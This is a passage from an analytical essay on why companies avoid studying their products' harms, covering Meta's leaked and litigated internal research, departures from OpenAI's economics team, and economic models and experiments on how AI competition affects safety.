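These experiments are only loosely comparable to a company's decision. A safety study can cost millions of dollars and take years, while participants could find out for free by clicking a button, which took a second. They also knew exactly what they might find out, and had no lawyers or shareholders to consider. Laboratory results also vary widely. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates of ignorance from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies using versions of the game. Small changes in wording or screen design can have large effects. We therefore can't infer from these experiments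 that about 40 per cent of companies avoid learning about harm.

The experiments make it plausible that employees would avoid some information even if the law stopped penalising companies for having it. Spiekermann argues that people find it easier to keep a convenient belief when those around them share it, which could make the problem worse inside a company. In most companies, as in the original game, people can remain ignorant without deciding to. The results suggest that requiring a manager to record a decision about whether to study a risk might be an inexpensive way to prompt some useful studies. This would probably do little at a company whose lawyers had already advised against studying the risk.

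### Reasons to find out anyway

Not testing a product can also be expensive. Merrell Dow did little safety testing on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and Wagner reports that the lack of adequate tests led to early liability. Later evidence suggested that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all, so better research might have protected the company. The threat of such claims gives companies some reason to test, especially if they expect favorable results, but plaintiffs usually still need evidence that the product caused the harm.

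Someone else may find that evidence. When cases of toxic shock syndrome rose in 1980, the US Centers for Disease Control linked the illness to tampons and asked manufacturers for their safety research. It received almost nothing, so it ran a second study and identified the bacterium responsible within three to four weeks. In the example of the free study and the $100 million fix, the firm would do better to accept the study if victims had more than about a 78 per cent chance of proving their case without it. Independent research can therefore make ignorance less attractive to companies. But toxic shock was a sudden, recognisable illness. Outsiders are much less likely to find strong proof of a harm that takes decades to appear or depends on several other people's decisions.

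Companies can also profit from knowing their products better. They may find a cheap fix or good news to advertise. Polinsky and Shavell's working paper cites an estimate that the 20 largest drug makers spent $800 million in 2003 on monitoring the safety of drugs already on the market, though regulation, rather than commercial interest, probably accounts for some of that spending. Under strict liability, a company may even want to publish bad news. If a drug is safer when taken with food, the company may lose a few sales by telling patients so, because the precaution is a nuisance, but it also reduces the harm it must pay for. This works because patients can change how they use the drug. People harmed indirectly by a product often don't use it, so instructions for safer use don't help them much.

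## Internal research on harm at Meta and OpenAI

The chemical makers in Wagner's cases mostly didn't test their products, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed researchers for years to study how its apps affected users. Leaks and lawsuits then turned their work into evidence against the company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hired economists to study how AI affects work, and at least two left during a dispute about publishing the results. Both companies looked for effects that could embarrass them, so their cases give some idea of what happens to such research when the findings become public or might become public.

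The evidence on Meta comes from internal documents, testimony by former staff and allegations by lawyers suing the company. Most of it concerns direct harm to users, which is easier to study than indirect harm. OpenAI's dispute was partly about lost jobs, an indirect harm.

### The 2021 disclosures

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and testified to the Senate that October. The best-known finding, from a slide about Instagram quoted in *2021 Facebook leak*, was that "we make body issues worse for one in three teenage girls". Nobody disputes that the documents are genuine. Facebook itself published some of them on 29 September 2021, while arguing that press reports had mischaracterised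 the research.

This objection had some merit. The researchers had asked girls who already felt bad about their bodies whether Instagram made things better or worse, so the figure did not describe one in three of all teenage girls. The girls' belief that Instagram made them feel worse also does not prove that it did. Facebook added that the same survey covered 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that for all except body image, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than hurt. Some of the other studies had only about 40 participants.

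The researchers also proposed remedies. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, found 70 distinct recommendations in the leaked studies. Project Daisy made like counts less visible to try to reduce teenagers' stress about them. Facebook and Instagram introduced it in November 2019. According to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reporting, the company's tests found no change in users' overall well-being. This result is useful because the remedy sounds sensible, and few people outside the company could have run the test.

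### Research after the leak

The clearest evidence of how the leak changed Meta's incentives is an email that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in September 2021, a day after the Journal's report on Instagram. The email became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," Zuckerberg told senior colleagues, according to iPhone in Canada's *Mark Zuckerberg Slams Apple for Dodging Teen Health Scrutiny* (2026). He presented Apple as having avoided criticism by leaving people responsible for what they did on its devices. He also cited a case in which Apple did try to address a problem, its plan to scan photographs for child sexual abuse material, which it dropped after a backlash.

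The email is primary evidence rather than a plaintiff's description, and Zuckerberg, who wrote it, had the power to end the research. However, it shows only that he was considering changes to Meta's research on social issues. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* reports that staff discussed disbanding some teams, moving sensitive studies outside the company or centralising access to them, and favoured centralising access. Meta replied that it remains committed to transparent, industry-leading research.

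Meta also tightened its rules for studying sensitive subjects such as children and harassment. The Washington Post reported the new guidance in September 2025, based on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. Lawyers advised researchers that they could reduce the risk of such research by involving a lawyer, so that legal privilege might keep the work out of court, or by describing findings more cautiously and avoiding words such as "illegal". A company can have good reasons for this advice, since researchers may misuse legal terms. But vague findings are less useful to the engineers who have to fix the problem, and privilege can keep findings from regulators.

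Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had researched Meta's virtual reality products for the company, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their written record of the claim. Savage testified that Meta avoided confirming that children under 13 were using its headsets because it would then have had to remove them.

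If Savage is right, this was a nearly textbook case of strategic ignorance. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being. It also pointed out that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13.

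The privacy rule is a good reason to delete a child's recording, but a weaker reason to keep no note that somebody had reported the problem. The 180 studies are evidence against any claim that Meta stopped researching harm, but we would also need to know which studies its lawyers refused and which ones researchers gave up proposing.

### Project Mercury

Another internal study, Project Mercury, became public in November 2025, though it predated Haugen's disclosures. Firstpost reports that Meta started it in late 2019 with the survey company Nielsen. They wanted to learn how Facebook affected people by having some of them stop using it. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

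This account comes from a court filing by Motley Rice, a law firm suing Meta and other platforms for US school districts, as described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The filing quotes internal documents in which one employee stated the finding, that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another compared silence about the results to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. The rest is the plaintiffs' allegation that Meta ended the work because it disliked the answer and later told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared, so outsiders could read only the passages the plaintiffs had chosen.

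Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the Mercury study because its method was flawed. He said the study had found that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. According to Meta, Mercury was a pilot for a larger study, and its designers had hoped to overcome the effect of such beliefs. Meta said that because the pilot failed to do this, running the full study made no sense. Stone also said that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and that Meta had spent more than a decade listening to parents, researching the issues that matter most and making real changes to protect teenagers. Meta had asked the court to strike the documents, but Stone said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

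In their filing, the plaintiffs say that Meta dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. This detail fits Meta's account better than they seem to allow. The phrase is a fair description of the methodological problem, even if it can also sound like a public relations excuse. Participants who have read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, and therefore report that they do. If Meta's researchers were making this argument in 2020, its spokesman did not invent it for the lawsuit.

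The flaw doesn't justify ignoring Mercury's result, though. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had already run a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their subjective well-being rose and they became less politically polarised, but they also knew less about the news. These participants knew they were off Facebook too, so neither study can fully confirm the other. But a similar result from independent researchers makes it unlikely that Mercury's finding was a fluke.

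### The 2026 settlement

In 2023 a group of states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the dangers. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to end the case and related claims by other states.

Reports differ on how many states took part in the Meta settlement, mainly because they count different things. Sorace's *Meta settles federal trial over claims Facebook, Instagram addict children* (2026) gives 29, the number of plaintiffs listed in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) gives 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, with a separate deal for Texas. The participant list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney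 General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) matches JURIST's count. Meta (2026) counts 52 attorneys general and about $18 billion because it includes Texas.

| Count | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| 29 | States in the federal case on trial |
| 47 | All states in the $17.1 billion agreement |
| 51 | Those 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
| 52 | The same 51 and Texas |

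The main agreement includes 47 states, or 48 counting Texas. Florida and New Mexico are not among them. A judge approved the main agreement the day it became public, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026).

The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. According to Meta's statement, it would pay another $5 billion only if YouTube and TikTok each adopted a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and made a matching payment. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the guaranteed payments of about $1.2 billion a year would be 0.6 per cent of that revenue.

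A court order now requires Meta to give teenagers a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and to block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must mute most notifications during school hours and offer teenagers a feed that its algorithms don't personalise. It must also stop showing them the number of likes on posts, although its own test of a similar idea found no effect on overall well-being. An auditor will report to the states on Meta's compliance for five years. Meta must also help establish an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent.

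The settlement did not establish that Meta had harmed anyone or buried research. In the joint motion, Meta disputed the claims and said that "its actions were reasonable and lawful at all times". James Speta, a law professor, thought that recent defeats, a growing number of lawsuits and angry parents had all contributed to Meta's decision to settle (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections*). Earlier in the year, a Los Angeles jury had ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a young woman who became hooked on their products, and a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for failing to protect children from predators (Claims Journal, 2026). Many other lawsuits continue.

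### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing research on how AI could damage the economy. Futurism's *Closed Book* notes that at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration. One was Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September 2025 and later joined METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

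Cunningham's farewell message is known only through people who saw it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham described a tension between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Futurism and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* turned this into a claim that the team had more or less become a propaganda or advocacy unit. Cunningham declined to comment to Wired, so eWeek's milder version is safer to rely on.

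Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message obtained by Wired that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should take responsibility for outcomes and build solutions as well as publish on problems. Kwon did not argue that the company should avoid hard subjects. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI responded publicly that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover how people use AI, its benefits and its effects on society.

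Kwon's argument works well for harms that OpenAI can fix. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, most people would rather the company corrected it than wrote a paper. But OpenAI can't solve unemployment by itself. Governments would have to pay for retraining or change the tax system, and employers and workers would have to make plans. They could all do this better with early warning. For a harm like this, publishing the finding may be the most useful thing the developer can do, and waiting for a solution could delay publication for years.

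The team's place in the company also gives some reason for concern. Gizmodo reports that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answers to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose earlier career was in political damage control. Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be true, but readers learn little from seeing good results if a company is free to hold back bad ones.

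The evidence about OpenAI is still much thinner than the evidence about Meta. No withheld study has surfaced, and the complaints may partly reflect the ordinary frustrations of academics who join a company. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper about cooperation with Askell, left OpenAI in 2024, partly because of limits on publishing. He said the company had become so prominent, and its releases so closely examined, that it was hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. His account suggests caution more than bad intent, though caution can keep findings from the public just as effectively.

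### Were the studies simply weak?

Meta argued that the studies were too weak to support what people said about them, which is partly right. The Instagram surveys recorded respondents' opinions about causes, and Mercury could not separate the effect of leaving Facebook from the effect of expecting to feel better. A company that published every pilot study would mislead people fairly often. Newspapers also tend to report the most alarming slide, so blunt writing meant for colleagues can mislead the public.

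However, a weak study of a serious question is usually a reason to do a better one. Meta was unusually well placed to do so, because it can change a feature for a random selection of users without telling them which version they have. This mostly prevents users' expectations from affecting the results, though secret experiments on people's moods raise ethical problems. Outside researchers can pay people to leave Facebook, but they can't change how it ranks posts. If Mercury's method was the only obstacle, we would expect Meta to have tried other methods. The filing alleges that Meta called off further work instead, and because of the settlement, the states' trial will not test Meta's explanation.

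Haugen's disclosures came too late to explain why Meta ended its 2019–2020 study, although the press was already hostile to the company by then. They explain the email about Apple and the legal advice on wording much better. There is moderately strong evidence that public exposure made research riskier for Meta and changed how its staff recorded their findings. The evidence that Meta found less harm as a result is weaker, because the company kept approving studies and nobody outside can compare them with the ones it would otherwise have run.

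### What other companies might learn

The settlement could lead other companies to study harm earlier, or to avoid having studies that could be used against them in court. Advocates drew different conclusions on the day of the settlement. James Steyer, in Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement* (2026), called it proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". The Center for Digital Democracy objected in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that Meta still earns nearly all its money by selling attention to advertisers. Both were talking about how Meta designs its apps, but a company could respond to the payment by making its product safer and still decide to keep fewer records.

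Suppose a company expects claims worth $10 billion if its product turns out to be harmful, and plaintiffs would have a 30 per cent chance of winning without its internal research. Its expected cost is $3 billion. If its own studies would raise their chance to 50 per cent, the expected cost rises to $5 billion. Even if the studies and any resulting changes are free, the company saves money only if the changes prevent more than 40 per cent of the harm, which would bring the claims below $6 billion and the expected cost below $3 billion. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company is worst off if it studies a harm and then does little about it, which it can avoid either by acting on its findings or by not doing the research.

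The states accused Meta of misleading the public, and a company's own studies are among the best evidence that it knew its statements were misleading. A company that doesn't study harm and makes no promises about safety is harder to accuse of this. A claim that a product's design is harmful depends less on what the company knew, so avoiding research gives less protection against it. Whether lawyers advise against internal research may therefore depend on which kind of claim they fear more.

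It is too soon to tell how other companies have responded, and it may remain hard to tell, because studies that nobody commissions leave no record. If the new research foundation works, it should give Meta less reason to avoid learning about harm, as independent research tends to do. But its data will come only from users who consent, and they may differ from those who don't. The data will also leave out people affected indirectly, such as newspaper readers who never opened the app.

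## Models of how competition affects care

How much care a company takes can depend on what its rivals do, as Zuckerberg's comparison of Meta with Apple suggests. In a race to the bottom, each rival lowers its care because the others do. Economists and AI researchers have modeled when this should happen. Their answers differ, largely because they make different assumptions about who suffers the harm and what wins customers.

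### Racing to be first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The term e measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

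Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is also roughly the follower's payoff from winning. Its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams, so it prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of only Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the enmity is halved, it chooses 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

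More teams make a close race more likely. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. A wider spread of abilities gives the leader more room to be careful, so the danger is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' abilities also increases the danger. With the same assumptions, two teams that knew neither their own ability nor the other's would each choose a safety level of 0.5, for a risk of 50 per cent instead of 67. Without this information, each cut in safety only slightly improves a team's odds of winning, but a team that knows it is just behind can be sure that a small cut would put it ahead.

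In this model, a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone else, but the teams still take risks because they care who wins. But each team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, so the model leaves out harms that developers have yet to discover.

Askell and colleagues describe how a race to the bottom could start in a more ordinary market. One company spends less on safety to develop faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others can recover their places by making the same cut. If they all do, the companies may end up in their original order, with every product more dangerous. In the worst case, companies keep cutting until winning is barely worth the risk to the winner.

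Drug companies also want to be first to market, but they don't seem to race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and buyers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. This works best for harms a trial can detect before the drug goes on sale, and a regulator can't require a test for a harm nobody has thought of.

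The argument also assumes that being first brings a reward. Late entrants can sometimes do better by copying the leader and learning from its mistakes, and a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast.

### The prize and the shared danger

A developer may rush because it wants the prize for leading, or because it ignores the danger its speed creates for others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two reasons. In its model, three AI developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them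 would destroy the future value of all three. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises that chance from one in three to 55 per cent.

When the developers in the model race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule (a limit that binds every competitor at once) that maximises their joint value, they take 69 months, and the probability falls to 6 per cent. Delay helps because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI becomes most dangerous.

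Gan explains the gap with what the paper calls a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. The paper measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A hurdle of 1 per cent means that a month's delay must reduce H by 0.01. For N racing developers:

racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by N because extra speed endangers all N developers, but each one considers only the danger to itself.

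With three developers, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, of which 0.25 comes from discounting, 0.5 from the danger to rivals that each developer ignores, and 7.5 from the contest. Without the contest, the hurdle would be 0.75 per cent. Under a common rule, it is only 0.25 per cent, because the developers count all the danger and none of them can gain on the others.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which of the two causes Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, most of the way to the 6 per cent under a common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the risk falls only to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then cuts it to 6. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed, including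 the prize, were three times as large.

| | If racing carries a 75 per cent risk | If racing carries a 25 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed second | 39 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Average of the two orders | 65 per cent | 44 per cent |

So the contest is the larger cause on average at the higher risk, but the ignored danger is larger at the lower one.

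These inputs are scenarios, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and included 25 per cent as a cautious lower value. More importantly, Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then chose the value of κ that produces this split. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain racing that fast, but not whether it is that strong in reality. If full-speed development carried a risk below about 12 per cent, no value of κ would produce the assumed race.

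The 69-month figure also depends on how quickly safety research progresses. In the main scenario, a year of this research cuts the later danger by almost two-thirds. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so even a common rule wouldn't slow developers down. The 69-month path also requires developers to stop nearly all capability research. If a common rule could delay them by at most a year, the risk would still be 47 per cent.

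In the model, the race could also end if every developer published its research findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added, because everyone would be working from the same technology. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals. Gan finds that restraint by one company has much less benefit, and that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 does not help with the speed of the race.

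Unlike most indirect harm, the catastrophe in Gan's model hits the developers themselves. Suppose instead that each developer bore only 1 per cent of the harm its speed added. Its hurdle would be 275 per cent a month with the contest and 25 per cent without it. In Gan's main scenario, a month's delay never reduces the danger by even 25 per cent, so the developers would go at full speed either way. Ending the contest might therefore do very little to reduce harm that falls mostly on outsiders, unless somebody also made developers pay for it.

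### When racing persists

Firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed when there are more firms. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm wouldn't leave because "whether they're in the market or not, they're affected anyway".

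For example, suppose a disaster would cost each firm $400 billion and the winner of the race gets a prize worth $100 billion. If two rivals are racing with a 30 per cent risk of disaster, a third firm that stays out expects to lose $120 billion. If it joins, the risk rises to 33 per cent and its expected loss from a disaster rises to $132 billion. But it also gets a one-in-three chance of the prize if no disaster happens, which is worth about $22 billion. Its overall expected loss is then about $110 billion, so it joins, although all three firms would be better off if nobody raced.

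*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more hopeful about very large dangers. In its model, two firms improve their technology while safety advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk losing all their future profits. When that risk is low, keeping pace with safety can't last, because either firm would gain by racing ahead. When it is moderate, the firms may race or keep pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, the firms wouldn't race constantly, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

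In one example with moderate risk, both firms would prefer to keep development in step with safety. But a leader that slowed down while its rival raced would end up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced too, and even this small loss is enough to keep the race going.

The two models differ partly in what a single firm can achieve. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can't escape a disaster by leaving the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's, danger depends only on the most advanced technology, so the leader can remove the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. Slowing down therefore achieves little if the rival is only weeks behind.

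Firms must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. If they can hide new technology until they release it, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. When the risk is moderate, a long enough delay in responding makes it impossible for firms to keep development in step with safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can't restart once they stop. Both firms may continue until disaster strikes if each would be slow to notice that the other had stopped, and they always do if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

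Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model learned about each other's ability and then made a single choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. A company that publishes its test scores may therefore encourage a rival to take risks, while one that lets inspectors confirm a pause may encourage the rival to pause too. However, *Racing to Ruin* finds that faster detection can sometimes tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

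In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits. If a technology harms only outsiders, and no court or regulator makes the firms pay, the modeled risk is zero however severe the harm, and development can't stay in step with safety.

### Spending on tests

In the race models, firms already know how dangerous their technology is. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) instead models the tests meant to reveal that danger. It places dangers on a severity scale from 0 to 10 and gives the tests a detection rate at each level. If the rate is k throughout a stretch of the scale of length L, the tests have a probability of exp(−kL) of missing every danger in that stretch.

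Suppose 5 is the point at which a developer should stop, and its AI has reached 10. With a detection rate of 0.5 throughout, the tests have an 8 per cent chance of missing that the AI has passed the limit. If the developer has built few tests for dangers above 6, so that the rate there is only 0.1, the chance rises to about 41 per cent. The developer would have had no warning of this weakness while its AI was below 6, because up to that point the tests work equally well in both cases.

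Bova and colleagues then suppose that developers under competitive pressure spend less and less on new tests. At first, tests from the better-funded years keep estimates of the danger accurate. Once AI passes the levels those tests cover, the estimates fall further and further behind the real danger. Tests for the most severe dangers suffer most. The early success may also persuade people that they understand the risks.

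This model comes closer than the others to the problem of unknown harm, because a developer that cuts its testing budget learns less about the dangers. But Bova and colleagues assume rather than derive that competition reduces spending on tests, and their numbers are only illustrations. They also assume that dangers lie on one scale and that a good enough test of the AI could find them. No laboratory test of a social media feed would have measured how newspaper publishers later responded to it, so indirect harm is probably harder to find than any danger on their scale.

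### Models in which competition increases care

Competition can also push companies to take more care. In Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, several firms build products on one provider's AI model. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes business from the others. The industry as a whole gains much less, because many of the customers have only moved from one agency to another. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

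Tsoy's formulas show how strong this effect could be. They measure the similarity of the agencies' services from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). At 0.5, a small saving on accidents is worth a third more to the agency that makes it than to the industry if there are two agencies, and 2.3 times as much if there are five. Gan's developers also want to take business from their rivals, but they do it by being early, while Tsoy's agencies do it partly by having fewer accidents.

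The result is less reassuring about the developer, the provider in this model, which may invest too little in safety because the agencies keep part of the benefit. Competition also reduces the agencies' profits, and sometimes reduces total investment in safety even while each agency invests more than the industry would choose. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and counts only accidents that cost the agencies money.

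Rivalry may even make companies release products too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Being first wins a larger share of the market, which can lead both to release too early. But if their systems are similar and private tests are poor, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens. Both may then wait when releasing would be better for the two firms together.

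That caution depends on harm appearing quickly. In Choi and colleagues' model, a release shows within one period whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. If a harm took 12 years to appear, a firm that waited a year would learn almost nothing from its rival's release and would still give up the advantage of being first.

### The safety that buyers notice

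Dafoe, who co-wrote the essay on structural risk, has suggested that competition rewards the safety that buyers notice and neglects the rest, which would reconcile the two views. None of the models above separates these two kinds of safety, but a simple example shows how competition could have both effects.

Suppose a company has 90 engineers to divide between new features, safety that buyers notice and safety that they don't. The return on each kind of work rises with the square root of the number of engineers doing it, and at first all three are equally valuable, so each gets 30 engineers. Stronger competition then doubles the value of features and noticed safety, because both now win customers from rivals. The value of unnoticed safety stays the same, since it comes only from avoiding lawsuits and satisfying the staff's consciences. The company now does best with 40 engineers on features,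 40 on noticed safety and 10 on unnoticed safety. Unnoticed safety therefore loses two-thirds of its engineers, even though the company has put more engineers on safety that buyers notice.

The loss depends on the company having a fixed number of engineers. If it could hire as many as it wanted at the same wage, it would add people to the first two kinds of work and keep all 30 on the third. Unnoticed safety would then fall behind the other two without getting worse. A company can raise money to hire more people but can't as easily get more time before a rival's release, so slow studies of remote effects are more at risk than work that extra staff could speed up.

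Dafoe's suggestion fits the models fairly well, but noticing a harm isn't always enough. In the 1950s, people in Los Angeles could see the smog, but a driver who bought a cleaner car would have breathed much the same air as before. Buyers have little reason to pay for a safer product if most of the harm falls on others. Heads of AI companies have publicly warned about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and in several of these models firms race despite that risk. Competition seems most likely to reward safety when buyers can tell which product is safer and benefit from choosing it.

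Indirect harm usually meets neither condition. Even a buyer who learned that a social media feed was making newspapers worse would gain almost nothing by avoiding the feed, because publishers would keep writing for everyone else.

Competition could in principle make buyers more aware of harms, since a company with a safer product has reason to publicise its rivals' faults, unless its own product does the same harm. Companies may also compete to appear safe without checking for the worst dangers. Bova and colleagues warn that this kind of competition favours tests for risks that shrink as AI becomes more capable, because developers can expect to do well on those tests.

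## Evidence on what competition does to care

Some models predict that competition makes firms less careful, and others predict the opposite. Researchers have studied the question in a laboratory game, scientists' work, car inspection stations and airlines. There is less evidence from AI companies, mainly a few recent decisions and the companies' stated reasons for them.

### A race in the laboratory

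In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid about 3p more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2.

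A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the group, of losing all their earnings from the race. Choosing it in half the rounds halved the risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the risk was capped at 90 per cent than when it was capped at 60. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. Participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time under both caps. A group with a 10 per cent cap, which the researchers added later, did so 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the group with the 60 per cent cap, and the gap in behaviour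 was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for such differences.

The rules help explain why even a 90 per cent cap deterred so few people. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe choice was enough to win, and under the cap it carried only a 10 per cent risk of losing the winnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what did predict unsafe choices. The clearest predictor was the other player's last move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if the other player had just done so. The evidence is weaker for falling behind, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just played safe, falling behind was associated with more unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe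 choice themselves, the estimates link falling behind to fewer unsafe choices.

These results are associations, because each player's choice depends on everything both players have done so far. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. And the risk fell on the player who took it, not on outsiders. People might be more careful if their mistakes would hurt a stranger, or they might avoid thinking about the stranger, as many did in Dana and colleagues' game.

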